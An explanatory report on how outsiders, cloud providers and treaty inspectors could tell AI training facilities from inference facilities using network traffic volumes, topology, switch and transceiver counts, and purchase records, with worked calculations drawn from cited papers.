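# Telling AI training facilities from inference facilities by their networks

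## What observers want to know about an AI facility

An AI data centre houses thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation), along with their power supply, cooling and networks. Companies use these facilities for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by repeated computation over data. The chips usually exchange the most data during pretraining, the first stage of training. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs such as a chatbot's replies, and leaves the weights unchanged. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the two are hard to tell apart on a single chip, because both consist of basic arithmetic. Across a whole facility, they differ in how much data the chips must send each other, so researchers have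 asked whether someone who does not run the facility could work out its purpose from its networks.

Dividing the work into training and inference is a slight simplification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help AI regulators, distinguishes four stages in a model's life: design, when researchers experiment; training on a large dataset; enhancement, which refines the trained model on a smaller dataset; and deployment. Enhancement changes the model's weights, so it belongs with training, though regulators mostly have the large pretraining run in mind.

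### A simple picture of a facility

An AI facility might have a hall of 10,000 accelerators, with eight in each server and the servers mounted in racks. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several chips share it, and each complete working copy of the model is called a replica. If each replica takes eight chips, the hall can hold 1,250 replicas. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common accelerators), while a cluster of only a few can run it.

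When the hall serves users, each replica handles its own requests and exchanges little with the other 1,249. If the hall is training a model instead, each replica uses a different portion of the data to compute a gradient, a set of corrections to the weights. The replicas then combine their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that they all apply the same update before the next round begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models training runs in which a round takes about a second and ends only when the slowest chip has finished.

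Three networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network uses very fast links to join accelerator chips within a server or rack. The backend, or scale-out, network is a separate fast network that joins chips across racks. The frontend network is the ordinary data-centre network for user requests, storage and management. During inference, a user's question arrives over the frontend, the chips of one replica exchange data over the scale-up network to process it, and the answer leaves over the frontend. A training run also draws its data from storage over the frontend, but then repeatedly sends gradients across the backend. The backend is therefore the natural place to look for a difference, although inference also uses it when a replica is too big for one rack.

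The reach of the fast links matters as much as their speed. A pod is a group of chips joined by fast links, with slower links or none to other groups. If the backend joins every rack in the hall at full speed, the hall is one pod of 10,000 chips. If the fast links stop at the rack door, the hall is a collection of small pods that can each serve a model but can't train a frontier model alone in a reasonable time.

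### Why anyone would sort facilities

Interest in whether a facility is used for training or inference comes largely from proposals to restrict large training runs but not inference. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a set amount of computation but let existing models keep running. Monitors would start by determining whether chips were being used for training or inference.

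Barnett uses the same disparity in chip numbers to explain the choice of target. A government can control training by concentrating on large clusters, but to contain a dangerous finished model it has to reach every small cluster able to run it, and it can hardly prove to a rival that it has deleted all the copies. There is also an economic reason to tell training from inference. Under the draft treaty, operators must switch off any chips about which inspectors cannot get enough assurance, so better ways of telling the two uses apart would let more chips stay on.

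Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose treaty proposal would halt the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Telling training from inference facilities is useful for other aims too. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, though he concedes that a regime built on legal liability or company safety reports has less use for such monitoring. A domestic regulator that requires developers to give notice of large training runs would want to know of unreported ones. The interest also extends beyond one institute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include limits on bandwidth or latency.

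The weak point of this approach is its assumption that running existing models is safe enough to permit. Barnett accepts that if a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, to detect prohibited uses such as weapons work or AI research, or to check that the chips ran only approved models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough that running them would greatly speed progress toward superintelligence. Anyone relying on that judgement now would have to reassess it for current models. If it no longer held, telling training from inference would still be useful, but it would not separate forbidden activity from allowed activity.

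### Capability, present use and past use

People who ask what a facility is "for" may want to know what it could do, what it is doing now, or what it did last month. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

According to Scher and Thiergart, an operator (the party that runs the facility) can show either that its chips are incapable of a large training run or that capable chips are not engaged in one. The network's design bears directly only on capability. Slow links between small pods are good evidence that the hall cannot train a frontier model in the usual way. Fast links everywhere show that it could, but not whether it does, because a company may train a model on a cluster and then turn the same cluster over to customers without rewiring it. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest closer monitoring of data centres with a history of frontier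 training, since these are the most able to contribute to it again.

A finding that a cluster can't be used for training holds only for the training methods in use at the time. Better ways of training across loosely connected sites could make the cluster useful later. Scher and Thiergart consider this the core problem with excluding facilities by size.

Determining a facility's current use requires live readings, such as traffic or power, and a clear definition of a positive result. Facilities seldom run one job at a time. In their simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues give nine-tenths of the computing load's peak power to one dominant job and divide the rest among four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. The "inference" version keeps all eight small jobs and replaces only the dominant one. Their detector therefore tests for a large training run where the operator has declared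 a large serving workload. It does not certify that a facility does no training, and a rule requiring that would be far harder to check.

Past use is even harder to establish, because a large facility can do a lot in a short gap between inspections. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator that analysts use as a unit of computing power) would need about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations at which their treaty bans training runs. At the same efficiency, the hall of 10,000 would reach that total in about 28 hours, so an inspector could be present for 28 days out of 30 and miss it. Frontier runs last much longer, which gives an observer many more chances to detect them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes large-scale development to mean thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months.

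Network cables don't record past traffic, so questions about the past depend on other records. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of its chips' jobs, lets others verify enough of the entries, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. One way to verify an entry comes from Shavit (2023), an early proposal for checking compliance with rules on training. Inspectors re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. This requires access to the code, which the operator may guard more closely than anything else it owns.

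### Three observers

What observers can learn about a facility depends on their access to it. An outsider gets no cooperation from the operator. A cloud provider has an owner's view of the machines it rents out. An inspector comes from outside the company to check the operator's claims and has a right of entry under a treaty or national law.

| Evidence | Outsider | Cloud provider | Inspector with access |
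|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Sales records, permits, company documents; incomplete | Its own orders and each customer's rentals | Declared inventory, checked by counting |
| Imagery | Satellite and aerial pictures | Has the building itself | Cameras inside the halls |
| Power | Estimates for the whole site | Readings for each cluster | Own meters, if the agreement allows them |
| Traffic counters | None | Traffic between servers | Operator's counters, or own devices on the links |
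| Cabling | At most, fibre routes outside | Full plans | Plans, checked against the actual cables |

Outside observers can learn most about who owns AI chips, less about where the chips are, and least about how they are used. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. According to Baker and colleagues, determining how a data centre is used takes much more than finding it, and they treat satellite pictures and public information as supplements to stronger methods. Trying out a company's public products does not help much either, because it cannot reveal work that the company keeps to itself.

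A cloud provider can see much more than an outside observer. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already hold billing data, which show what hardware a customer requested and for how long, and they already monitor power and network use across a cluster to keep the service healthy. Some also record how hard each accelerator is working. An order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network suggests large-scale training even before the customer has run anything. But cloud services are designed so that the provider normally cannot look at a customer's code or data, and a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider that could supply this information.

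In principle, the inspector is in the strongest position. The draft treaty allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, declarations of workloads and the re-running of declared jobs. It also requires each party to list its chips' interconnects in a register. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology, whereas many of the technical tools have yet to be built or seriously tested. But the inspector may face a state that wants to cheat and has the means to do it, an opponent the cloud provider usually does not face. Scher and Thiergart suppose that such a state might accept training 20 per cent slower to make the work look like inference. Readings from the operator's own equipment are then less trustworthy than readings from the inspector's meter.

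Scher and Thiergart say that reading the code would be the simplest way for any of the three to learn what the chips are doing, but they expect governments to guard that code about as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Monitoring networks and power use is attractive largely because it reveals much less.

### Misses and false alarms

Observers need a classifier, which is a rule that uses their readings to label each stretch of activity as training or permitted work. A miss occurs when the classifier labels a forbidden training run as permitted work, and a false alarm occurs when it labels permitted work as training. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it labels as training.

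Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate is informative alone, because a classifier can avoid all misses by flagging every job, or all false alarms by flagging none. Most real classifiers have an adjustable threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. A single accuracy figure can't replace the two rates. If one job in a hundred is a forbidden run, a program that always answers "permitted" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every forbidden run.

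Kimpson and colleagues rightly report their detection rate together with a false-alarm rate. On simulated power data, with an operator who makes no attempt to hide, their method detects at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Each observation lasts five minutes, so there are 288 in a day, and an honest facility would set off about three false alarms a day if every flag counted by itself. For a verdict on a whole day, they use a stricter rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

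Violations are also rare, which makes matters worse. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and ten of them are secretly training. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will produce about nine correct flags and fifty wrong ones. With a detection rate of 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about half the flags would be correct. This is why *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice, when a wrong flag means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The warning refers to classifiers that had reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling ten kinds of AI model apart, on jobs that researchers had mostly run themselves. Real customers' jobs would be more varied.

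The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A cloud provider that could lose a customer over a false accusation has reason to keep alarms rare. A treaty inspector has more reason to fear a miss, since nobody can reliably undo the training of a dangerous model, and can tolerate more false alarms if each one leads only to a closer look. Before relying on a false-alarm rate, both should check which permitted jobs it was measured on. The detector of Kimpson and colleagues responds to any regular rhythm in the power draw, whatever the cause, so a site full of permitted jobs with a similar rhythm would produce false alarms at a higher rate than the 1 per cent they report.

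## How much data training and inference send between machines

Training sends more data than inference, and how much more depends on the model, how engineers divide it among chips, and where in the network an observer counts the bytes.

### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each training step has four stages. In the forward pass, each replica runs its own portion of the text through the layers and predicts the next tokens. In the backward pass, each replica works back through the layers to compute its gradient, which contains one number for each weight. The all-reduce and the weight update follow. If each replica fit on one chip, the chips would send each other almost nothing except during the all-reduce.

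Dividing a replica among several chips creates traffic during the forward and backward passes too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes three ways to do this. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next chip. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must combine partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. Each token uses only a few experts. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back at every such layer. Developers combine these methods with data parallelism, in which whole replicas work on different data. The training run for Falcon-180B, for example,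 had 64 replicas of 64 chips each.

In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data eight chips exchange when training a small model similar to GPT-2. Under tensor parallelism, the chips perform an all-reduce on 50 MB of activations every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Over the model's 12 layers, that comes to about 2.4 GB for each batch of text. Pipeline parallelism sends 50 MB across each boundary between chips in the forward pass and 50 MB back in the backward pass. Data parallelism exchanges 256 MB of gradients, but only once per update. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, on the scale-up network, and let pipeline and gradient traffic use the slower backend.

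How much an all-reduce sends depends on how the replicas carry it out. If each of n replicas sent its whole gradient to all the others, each would send n − 1 copies. A ring is far cheaper. Each replica cuts its gradient into n equal pieces and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour. On the first trip round the ring, each replica adds its own numbers to the piece it receives and passes on the sum, until every replica holds one finished piece. On the second trip, the finished pieces go round so that every replica ends up with all of them. Each trip takes n − 1 transfers of one piece, so for a gradient of M bytes:

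data sent by each replica per step = 2 × (n − 1)/n × M

Each replica also receives this amount. A replica sends M when there are two replicas, 1.75M when there are eight, and 1.98M when there are a hundred. The traffic per replica hardly changes once a run has more than a few dozen replicas, but the total across the facility keeps growing.

*Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, 2026), a draft internet standard, calls the two trips reduce-scatter and all-gather, naming them separately because software often runs them separately. In traces from a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, reported in *NIXT* (2026), reduce-scatter accounted for 58.5 per cent of the bytes and all-gather for 41.2 per cent. Searching these traces for operations labelled "all-reduce" would find less than 0.4 per cent of the traffic. About 70 per cent of the bytes went through network cards,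 and the rest stayed on NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up connection.

### One served request

A replica answers a request in two stages. In prompt processing, or prefill, it runs a forward pass over all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each one. These results are the cached context, or KV cache. In token generation, or decode, it produces one token per forward pass and rereads the cache each time so it doesn't have to recompute the earlier text. Inference has no backward pass, gradients or weight updates.

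A replica divided among chips still has heavy internal traffic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that with tensor parallelism, every forward pass requires all-reduces within servers, and also between them if the replica spans several. These all-reduces combine activations rather than gradients, so their presence does not prove that a facility is training.

Network delay matters more in inference than in training because a user is waiting for each token. In training, engineers can break an all-reduce into smaller parts and compute while the parts are in transit, accepting some extra delay. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper from Meta, inference mostly sends small and medium-sized messages, with a few megabytes in each exchange between experts, while gradient exchanges in training carry large volumes.

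If one replica handles a request from start to finish, only text has to enter and leave it, and text is very little data.

### A model with 671 billion parameters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (weights). At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, its gradient occupies 1.34 TB. Each replica sends and receives that amount in every step. They consider 10 seconds a reasonable step length, which gives a combined rate of about 260 GB/s.

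This calculation counts one pass in each direction, but a ring needs two. In a large ring, a replica sends about 2.68 TB per step and receives the same amount. It sends at 268 GB/s, so the published figure happens to be close to the correct rate for one direction. If the replica occupies 72 chips, that rate is about 2,150 Gbit/s for the whole replica, or 30 Gbit/s per chip. Counting one pass would give 15 Gbit/s per chip.

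For inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each chip handles about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. A 72-chip node then needs about 1.4 MB/s, or 0.16 Mbit/s per chip. With two passes counted, training sends nearly 190,000 times as much data as inference. They round this ratio down to 100,000, and they measured a ratio of about that size on a small two-server prototype.

The training rate depends heavily on how long each step takes. With one-second steps, as in the power simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, each chip would have to send about 300 Gbit/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports steps of 19.9 seconds in a real run, which trained the model from which DeepSeek developed R1 on 2,048 GPUs. With steps that long, the rate in the example would be 15 Gbit/s instead of 30.

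A training step takes longer when it covers more tokens. DeepSeek's cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, or about 63 million per step. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) assumes 1 million per step for a model with a trillion parameters. With the same model and chips, replicas would exchange gradients about 60 times as often at 1 million tokens per step as at 63 million. An operator can therefore reduce average traffic by using larger batches, but Epoch AI notes that returns diminish beyond a critical batch size. Low-communication training cuts average traffic much further by letting replicas go many steps without synchronising.

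### Why the links are faster than the average

A chip that sends an average of 30 Gbit/s may need a much faster link, because gradients become available only during the backward pass and the update has to wait for the all-reduce to finish. DeepSeek gave each GPU its own 400 Gbit/s port. In the example, each chip must send about 37 GB per step. This takes three-quarters of a second at 400 Gbit/s but the full ten-second step at 30 Gbit/s, and the chips sit idle for any part of that time that does not overlap with computing. Pipeline and expert traffic also use the same ports.

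Avesani and colleagues describe the resulting traffic as bursts lasting milliseconds, in which the data rate can approach the full speed of the link, separated by periods of computing with little or no traffic. Measurements of a 145-billion-parameter model in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) show this on-off pattern within a single training step, with blocks of communication that repeat regularly.

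Infrequent readings hide these bursts. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a Japanese cluster, acknowledges that its 60-second readings smooth them out and may underestimate peak demand. Such readings can still show how much data crossed a link, but not the timing of traffic within a step, which is often more distinctive evidence.

### Heavy traffic inside a replica

The gap of 190,000 applies only to traffic between replicas. DeepSeek's own training run illustrates how much traffic can flow inside a replica. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. One complete set of experts took up 1,024 GPUs, so the 2,048-GPU cluster held only two sets.

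In this layout, each GPU exchanged gradients for about a thousandth of the expert weights. At 16 bits per number, this is 1.3 GB per step, or an average of about 0.5 Gbit/s. Gradients for the other weights, which had more copies, added to this total, but sending activations to and from the experts produced much more traffic. At each of the model's 61 layers, a token's activations, about 7,000 numbers, could go to up to four servers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. For 63 million tokens per step, this gives an upper bound of about 60 Gbit/s per GPU for the forward pass, averaged over the whole step, and the backward pass adds more.

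Inference with the same kind of model produces the same kind of traffic. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum generation speed when each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each chip sends about 6 MB per layer, which takes 121 microseconds on a 400 Gbit/s link. They assume that computing overlaps perfectly with communication, so the links are always in use, which gives a limit of 67 tokens per second for each user. Real systems spend more time computing and use their links less. Even so, an inference chip can in principle send data at more than ten times the 30 Gbit/s average in the gradient example.

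An observer who counted bytes at the edge of a server could therefore see heavy traffic in both training and inference. To see the difference between them, the observer has to count at the edge of a replica, which is a full copy of the model, and replicas vary in size. Van Berkel puts a replica of a trillion-parameter model in one rack, so only gradients cross between racks during training. In DeepSeek's run, a replica spanned more than one rack, so a count at the edge of each rack would also have included expert traffic.

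Larger replicas also narrow the gap. The two halves of DeepSeek's cluster had to exchange at least 540 Gbit/s of gradients on average. If 1,024 chips each served users at 10,000 tokens per second, their text would amount to about 0.16 Gbit/s. The ratio would fall from 190,000 to roughly 3,000, which is still very large.

### Inference traffic that narrows the gap

Operators increasingly spread a model's experts over many chips when they serve it. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) tests DeepSeek-R1 with its experts spread 128 ways. Calabria gives 96-way parallelism as an example and notes that it creates dense traffic between servers at every expert layer. Hardware makers have responded by extending fast links beyond the server. On Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix384, the bandwidth for expert traffic reaches 392 GB/s, which *UBEP* (2026) puts at more than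 ten times that of earlier clusters. The expert traffic therefore stays inside a pod, but the pod is much larger than the eight-chip server that could hold a small model.

Inference requires communication between replicas when operators split prompt processing and generation between different servers. The prompt servers and generation servers each hold a copy of the model, and the cached context has to be sent from one copy to the other. Prompt processing is limited mainly by computing speed and generation by memory speed, so separating them lets operators use their hardware better. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls the separation standard for large-scale serving. *ARK* (2026) lists examples that include the system behind Moonshot's chatbot Kimi and a published deployment of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 GPUs.

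Cached context is far larger than the text it represents. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 KB for each token, compared with two bytes for the token itself, and Zhao and colleagues give 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If prompt servers for DeepSeek-V3 processed 10,000 tokens per second per chip and sent all the resulting cache elsewhere, each chip would send 5.6 Gbit/s. Gradient exchange in the earlier example needs only about five times as much bandwidth.

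Benchmarks of other models give rates in the same range. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, an eight-GPU server running MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 Gbit/s of cached context, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, and a cluster of 512 such GPUs would need to send 3.8 Tbit/s. In newer designs, most layers keep a state that does not grow with the prompt, instead of storing context for every token. Four models of this type produce 3 to 8 Gbit/s per server under the same conditions. Moonshot's researchers conclude that such models could process prompts in one data centre and generate answers in another. In their case study, 32 GPUs handling long prompts send 13 Gbit/s to a second cluster. They calculated this figure from measured speeds using a model of the system, rather than measuring live traffic.

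*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a week of production records for one application from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In the median hour, moving the cache took on average 1.10 times as long as processing the prompt. This ratio does not measure how full the links were, and one application may not be typical. The paper also gives a reason to expect more such traffic from AI agents. When an agent adds a tool's output to a long conversation, the prompt server computes only the new tokens, but the system often has to move the cache for the entire conversation.

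Loading a model also causes a spike in traffic. At 16 bits per weight, a 671-billion-parameter model occupies 1.34 TB, as much as its gradient. Reloading every replica once a day would add an average of 15.5 MB/s per replica, about ten times the token traffic. Training sends twice the model's size every ten seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that data moves in only one direction during loading, while replicas in training both send and receive. Reinforcement learning combines much inference with some conventional training, and does not fit either pattern neatly.

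The rates below are averages per chip. They come from different models and assumptions, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

| Traffic | Route | Gbit/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Experts during generation, theoretical maximum | Inside a replica | 400 |
| Gradients, 671 billion parameters, 10-second step | Between training replicas | 30 |
| Cached context, MiniMax-M2.5 | Prompt servers to generation servers | 7.5 |
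| Cached context, Moonshot's case study | Between two clusters | 0.4 |
| Loading 671 billion parameters once a day | Storage to replica | 0.002 |
| Text of prompts and answers | Into and out of a replica | 0.0002 |

When inference sends this much data, the pattern of the traffic becomes more informative than its volume. A cache transfer goes one way, from a prompt server to a generation server, and *ARK* notes that the system knows the transfer's size and destination as soon as the prompt server has finished. The timing of these transfers depends on when users' requests arrive. In training, every replica in the run sends and receives gradients at every step. An observer can see these differences only by seeing which machines are communicating, because total bytes don't show them.

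Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their estimates ignore techniques such as cached context and that production inference could send much more data than their tests did. They propose a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. The MiniMax server would send about 7,500 times that much while only processing prompts. A limit that low could work only if the prompt servers and the generation servers they feed were inside the same boundary.

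## What topology, switches and optics show

Switches and cables are easier to observe than traffic, which changes from second to second. They stay in place for years, and an observer can count them on an invoice or in the data hall. The number of switches and links limits how much data the chips can exchange, so this equipment is good evidence of a facility's capability.

### Leaves, spines and cores

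A switch forwards data between the cables plugged into it. No switch has enough ports for thousands of accelerators, so engineers arrange many switches in tiers. In a two-tier (leaf-spine) network, accelerators plug into leaf switches, and every leaf switch connects to every spine switch.

Suppose that every switch has k ports and the network is non-blocking, so every machine can send at full speed at once. Each leaf then needs as many links going up as down, so it connects to k/2 accelerators below and k/2 spines above. Each spine has k ports and can reach k leaves. This gives:

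two tiers: k leaves + k/2 spines = 3k/2 switches, serving k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints

With 64-port switches, 96 switches serve 2,048 endpoints, which is the number of GPUs DeepSeek used to train V3.

A bigger hall needs a third tier. Engineers build blocks of k/2 leaves and k/2 spines, each serving k²/4 endpoints, and join k of these blocks through core switches, also called superspines. *Topological Coded Distributed Computing* (2020) gives the count for each layer:

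three tiers: k²/2 leaves + k²/2 spines + k²/4 cores = 5k²/4 switches, serving k³/4 endpoints

At k = 64, the network has 2,048 leaf, 2,048 spine and 1,024 core switches, for a total of 5,120 switches serving 65,536 endpoints. Networking papers call the blocks pods, but this report counts the whole network as one pod because the links between blocks are as fast as the links within them.

These networks are called fat-trees because their total capacity does not shrink towards the top. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the number of links between switches as k³/2, or 131,072 in this case. Adding one link for each accelerator brings the total to 196,608, or three per accelerator.

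Switch ports are just as easy to count. According to *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013), each endpoint uses three ports in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one. A buyer can estimate the network's cost by multiplying the number of ports by the price per port. An observer can use the port count at a site to estimate how many accelerators its network could connect. In a three-tier network, 327,680 ports would be enough to connect 65,536 accelerators at full speed.

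### Cheaper networks that can still train

An operator can save money by giving each leaf switch fewer links to the spines than to the accelerators. The oversubscription ratio compares the capacity in each direction, so a 4:1 leaf has four times as much capacity to the accelerators as to the spines. Calabria gives 1:1 as the target for training and says 2:1 or 4:1 may be acceptable for inference. If operators kept to this, the ratio would be a good clue to a hall's purpose.

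When only the leaves of a three-tier network are oversubscribed, at r:1, each accelerator still needs its own leaf port, but r accelerators share the four ports further up. The network therefore needs 1 + 4/r switch ports and 1 + 2/r links per accelerator. At 2:1, that is three ports instead of the five in a non-blocking network, a saving of 40 per cent. *Automated Design of Torus Networks* (2013) likewise found that 2:1 networks were cheaper than non-blocking ones, but by less than a factor of two.

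Oversubscription does not rule out training. In the example of the model with 671 billion parameters, each chip sent gradients at an average of 30 Gbit/s. On a 4:1 network, a chip with a 400 Gbit/s port still has at least 100 Gbit/s across the hall. At that rate, the exchange would take about three seconds per step, instead of three-quarters of a second at full port speed. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, the ten-second step would lengthen to only about 12 seconds.

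*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a paper on networks for very large clusters, argues that full capacity across the whole network makes no sense for AI, because much of the traffic is local and the software that assigns jobs to machines can keep it local. The paper's full fat-tree would have four tiers, with 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between them, enough for about 800,000 accelerators if each switch has 64 ports. It would cost far more than the 10 per cent of a data centre's budget that operators commonly allow for networking, so even a company building solely for training has reason to buy less network capacity.

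A training facility can buy less network equipment by exploiting the pattern of gradient traffic. When every rack holds a replica of the model, the first chip in one rack exchanges gradients mainly with the first chip in the others, because they hold the same part of the model. A rail-optimised network connects the chips in each server to different leaf switches, so that chips in matching positions share a leaf switch and most gradients cross only that switch. A stricter design removes the links between these groups of chips, which are called rails. With 65,536 chips in 72-chip racks, each rail would join about 910 chips, few enough for a two-tier network with three switch ports per chip.

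A 2:1 oversubscribed network also needs three ports per chip. An order for about 3,070 switches would therefore fit either a network that Calabria considers acceptable for inference or one designed to exchange gradients at full speed. The cabling plan would show which one it was. With strict rails, a chip can reach only its counterparts in other racks, so a failed chip is hard to replace with a spare in a different position. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* recommends fewer, larger rails for this reason.

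Optical circuit switches complicate the count further. An ordinary switch turns light into electrical signals, reads each packet and turns the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch directs the light from one fibre into another, often with tiny mirrors. The mirrors move in milliseconds, though *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* cites reports that a complete change of connections takes seconds, because the transceivers and network cards have to restart. If r fibres run from each rack to such switches, the operator can connect the racks in any pattern that uses at most r links per rack, provided the optical switches have enough ports. An inspector who found the racks unconnected in the morning could find them joined in a ring by the afternoon. The number of fibres leaving each rack is therefore better evidence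 of capability than the connections on one day.

These designs can also be cheap. *TopoOpt* (2022), which designs an optical network around each training job, estimates that a full fat-tree of the same bandwidth would cost 3.2 times as much on average. *ACOS* (2026) describes a 16-GPU cluster joined in rings by 16 very small optical switches, which cost $125.50 per GPU, less than one 800 Gbit/s transceiver. Both are research designs, and 16 GPUs are far too few for frontier training. But an observer who looks only for large orders of ordinary switches could overlook a training network like these.

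### Equipment for 65,536 chips

To see how large the difference in equipment can be, compare two halls with 65,536 chips each. One has a non-blocking backend as well as a frontend, and the other has only a frontend. The comparison assumes that:

- both halls use the same 72-chip racks, about 910 of them, with copper scale-up links inside, so this equipment is identical and drops out;
- each chip on the backend has one port;
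- each server holds four chips and has one 200 Gbit/s frontend port, and the frontend is a three-tier network oversubscribed 4:1 at the leaves;
- all switches have 64 ports, every port is in use and there are no spares;
- every link in these networks is optical, with a transceiver at each end.

The table adds the cheaper backends for comparison. Real networks would need slightly more switches, because some ports always stay empty.

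| Network | Switches | Links | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking backend | 5,120 | 196,608 | 393,216 |
| Backend oversubscribed 2:1 | 3,072 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Backend with 72 separate rails | 3,072 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Backend oversubscribed 4:1 | 2,048 | 98,304 | 196,608 |
| Backend joining one chip per rack | 43 | 1,820 | 3,640 |
| Frontend, present in both halls | 512 | 24,576 | 49,152 |

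With its frontend included, the first hall needs 5,632 switches and about 442,000 transceivers, while the second needs 512 switches and about 49,000 transceivers. The first hall has eleven times as many switches, about nine times as many transceivers, and 65,536 extra network ports across its servers. An inspector with access to both halls could easily tell them apart.

The gap depends on the assumptions, however. If both halls had the same non-blocking frontend, the second would need 1,280 switches and the first only five times as many. If the first hall used copper for the short links between chips and leaves, its backend would need four transceivers per chip instead of six, or 262,144 in total. An all-optical backend oversubscribed 2:1 would need the same number.

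*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* also considers connecting only one chip in each rack to the backend. In this hall, that would take about 43 switches. At 400 Gbit/s per rack, the 671-billion-parameter replicas would need 54 seconds to exchange gradients, so training would take more than five times as long as with ten-second steps. That would deter most companies, but the backend would be small enough that it could pass for part of the frontend.

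### Who sees the purchases

The switch vendor knows the most about a purchase, including the model, the port speed, the quantity, the buyer and often the delivery address. A distributor knows the same about the orders it handles, but may not know where the buyer will install the switches. Customs officers see only equipment that crosses a border, classified under broad tariff categories that cover many kinds of network gear.

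ITPro's *Why networking is just as important as compute in AI data centers* reports estimates from Dell'Oro Group, a market analysis firm, of the share of AI backend ports at each speed. These estimates describe the whole market, so they cannot be used to identify the network in a particular hall.

Investors see even less. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported capital spending of $34.9 billion for the quarter, about half of it on short-lived assets. These were mainly GPUs and CPUs, but also included replacements for old servers and network equipment. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, and said higher component prices had contributed to the total. Neither breakdown gives a figure for switches or transceivers.

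By a rough calculation, one hall's backend could easily go unnoticed in such a total. The networking budget in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* is $5 billion. Spread over about 800,000 accelerators, that is $6,250 each, or about $410 million for 65,536 accelerators, which is 1 per cent of what Microsoft spent in the July quarter. A full fat-tree would cost more, but probably not enough to stand out.

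Even a vendor's records can mislead, because a large cloud company places bulk orders for many sites and decides later where the equipment will go. Bulk orders also earn discounts, which *TopoOpt* cites as a reason network costs are hard to estimate. Spending doesn't reliably indicate capacity either, since the choice of hardware can change the price of a network without changing what it can do. *Automated Design of Torus Networks* priced a 648-node fat-tree at about $1,060 per port with small switches throughout and $1,930 with large modular switches at the core, though these prices are old.

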